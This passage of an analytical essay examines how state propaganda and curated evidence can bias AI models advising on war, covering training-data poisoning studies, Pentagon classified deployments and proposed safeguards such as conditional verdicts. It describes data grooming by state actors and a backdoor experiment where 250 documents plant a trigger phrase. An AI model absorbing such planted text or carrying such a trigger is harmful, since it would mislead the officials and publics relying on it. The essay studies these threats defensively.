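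In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, the *Nature* paper mentioned earlier, Waight, Yang and colleagues matched 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in a large public training dataset, 1.64 percent of the total, to media that the Chinese state coordinates. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent. They then further trained Llama 2, an older model, on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

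Their study shows that state media can influence a model, but not that China wrote the text with models in mind. Some people clearly do. In *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, Lautman recounts Bloomberg's reporting on a Russian contractor's leaked plans to build Wikipedia clones and fake think tanks for AI developers to scrape. The plans are evidence of what the contractor wanted to do, but contractors tend to exaggerate what they can achieve.

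Planting enough text may not be difficult. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* cites research by Anthropic and two British institutes, which found that 250 documents can be enough to alter a model's behaviour, whatever its size. But that experiment trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Getting a model to state as fact that Ukraine shelled a kindergarten, despite thousands of reports that it did not, is probably much harder.

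### What do models on classified networks see?

A government could avoid most planted propaganda by running its AI on a closed network, but then its own officials would control nearly everything the AI reads.

The United States already uses language models in this way. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their systems on its classified networks. The purposes include combining data and helping soldiers make decisions, according to Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*. Anthropic's Claude had been available on classified systems earlier through the contractor Palantir, and To Vima's *ΗΠΑ* (2026) reports that the military used it in the war with Iran. After a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon began replacing Claude. Vincent's *DOD poised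 to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that a senior official said in September that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models.

Much less is public about the data these models use. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would, among other things, "enhance military decision making". But the government blacked out large parts of the documents, and published accounts don't seem to establish who selects the models' data or whether the models can access anything beyond the classified network. Such networks are normally separate from the public internet, so a model on one can presumably use only what somebody has loaded or connected. Officials could load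 newspapers and foreign governments' statements as well as secret reports, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

The contracts also started an argument about whether models may refuse requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on a document that called for "minimal refusal rates". According to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, OpenAI and the Pentagon said it was only a draft, and OpenAI denied ever agreeing to the phrase. Refusing to help is different from declining to give a verdict on weak evidence, but developers who train a model to refuse less often should check that it can still flag when a general's file doesn't support a conclusion.

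Emil Michael, the official who spoke to Vincent, thinks the Pentagon made a mistake by relying on a single model, since the leading company can change every month or even every week. That is a good reason to use several models, but doing so doesn't protect against selected evidence if they are all given the same file.

### What would help?

Independent evidence is the most obvious remedy, and commercial satellites now provide a lot of it. They can show whether an army has massed at a border, but not what its leaders intend. A government can also restrict the supply, as the United States did in 2001 when it bought exclusive rights to the best commercial images of Afghanistan.

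A check also has to be quite strong if the state knows about it in advance. In the persuasion example, suppose an outside observer exposes half of all unreal threats and never dismisses a real one. If the state doesn't change its inquiry, the observer exposes 15 of the 30 unreal threats it reports, and mistaken wars fall by half. But the state can loosen the inquiry so that it reports 60 of the 70 unreal threats. The observer then exposes 30 of them, which leaves the AI with 30 real threats and 30 unreal ones, so the chance that a threat is real is still 50 percent. To reduce mistaken wars, the observer must expose more than 4 in 7 unreal threats. If it exposed 8 in 10, there would be at most 14 mistaken wars.

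Blocking propaganda sites is easier but less effective. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in one of 34 answers, compared with 30 without the list. But about as many answers agreed with the false claims with the list as without it (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), perhaps because other sites had repeated them. An AI that judges whether an attack is coming also needs to read what the enemy's government publishes, if only to find out what it is telling its own people.

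The AI can ask for what is missing, such as every photograph of a site instead of the best ten, or the names of the agencies that disagreed. Suppose that in 100 cases, equally convincing photographs show a suspected weapons factory. The suspicion is right in 60 cases, and in 20 of the other 40, the state's spies have proof that it is wrong. If the state hides that proof, the AI puts the chance of a weapons factory at 60 percent in every case. If that is enough for it to endorse war, it does so in all 100 cases, including the 20 in which the state knows that there is no threat.

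Suppose somebody who has seen the whole archive truthfully tells the AI whether it contains proof of innocence. The AI's estimate falls to zero in those 20 cases and rises to 75 percent in the other 80. An honest government gains from this too, because its case becomes stronger. The answer is useful only if it comes from someone the cabinet can't remove from their post for giving it, such as an independent inspector or a parliamentary committee with access to secrets. If the cabinet answers for itself, the AI again has to interpret what the cabinet leaves out.

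When nobody can supply the missing evidence, the AI can make its verdict conditional on what it has seen. In the factory example, it could tell ministers that the chance is 75 percent if they have withheld nothing and 60 percent if they hide whatever weakens their case. Claude's answer about Volnoye was a simple version of this, and shows that current models can detect when all their sources lead back to one government, though they don't do so reliably. When their answers repeated a contested claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it 60 percent of the time and Mistral only 20 percent.

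The same caution applies to moral standards that depend on the government's conduct. A file that the cabinet prepared is poor evidence of its intentions or of how seriously it tried to negotiate. If an AI has read only that file and concludes that the war would be a last resort, it should say that this conclusion assumes the account of the talks is complete.

Ministers can still drop the conditions when they present the AI's verdict in public. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies published an assessment of Iraq's weapons that left out caveats contained in their classified version from the same month. Before voting on a war, a parliament should therefore insist on reading the AI's whole answer and a list of the evidence it had.
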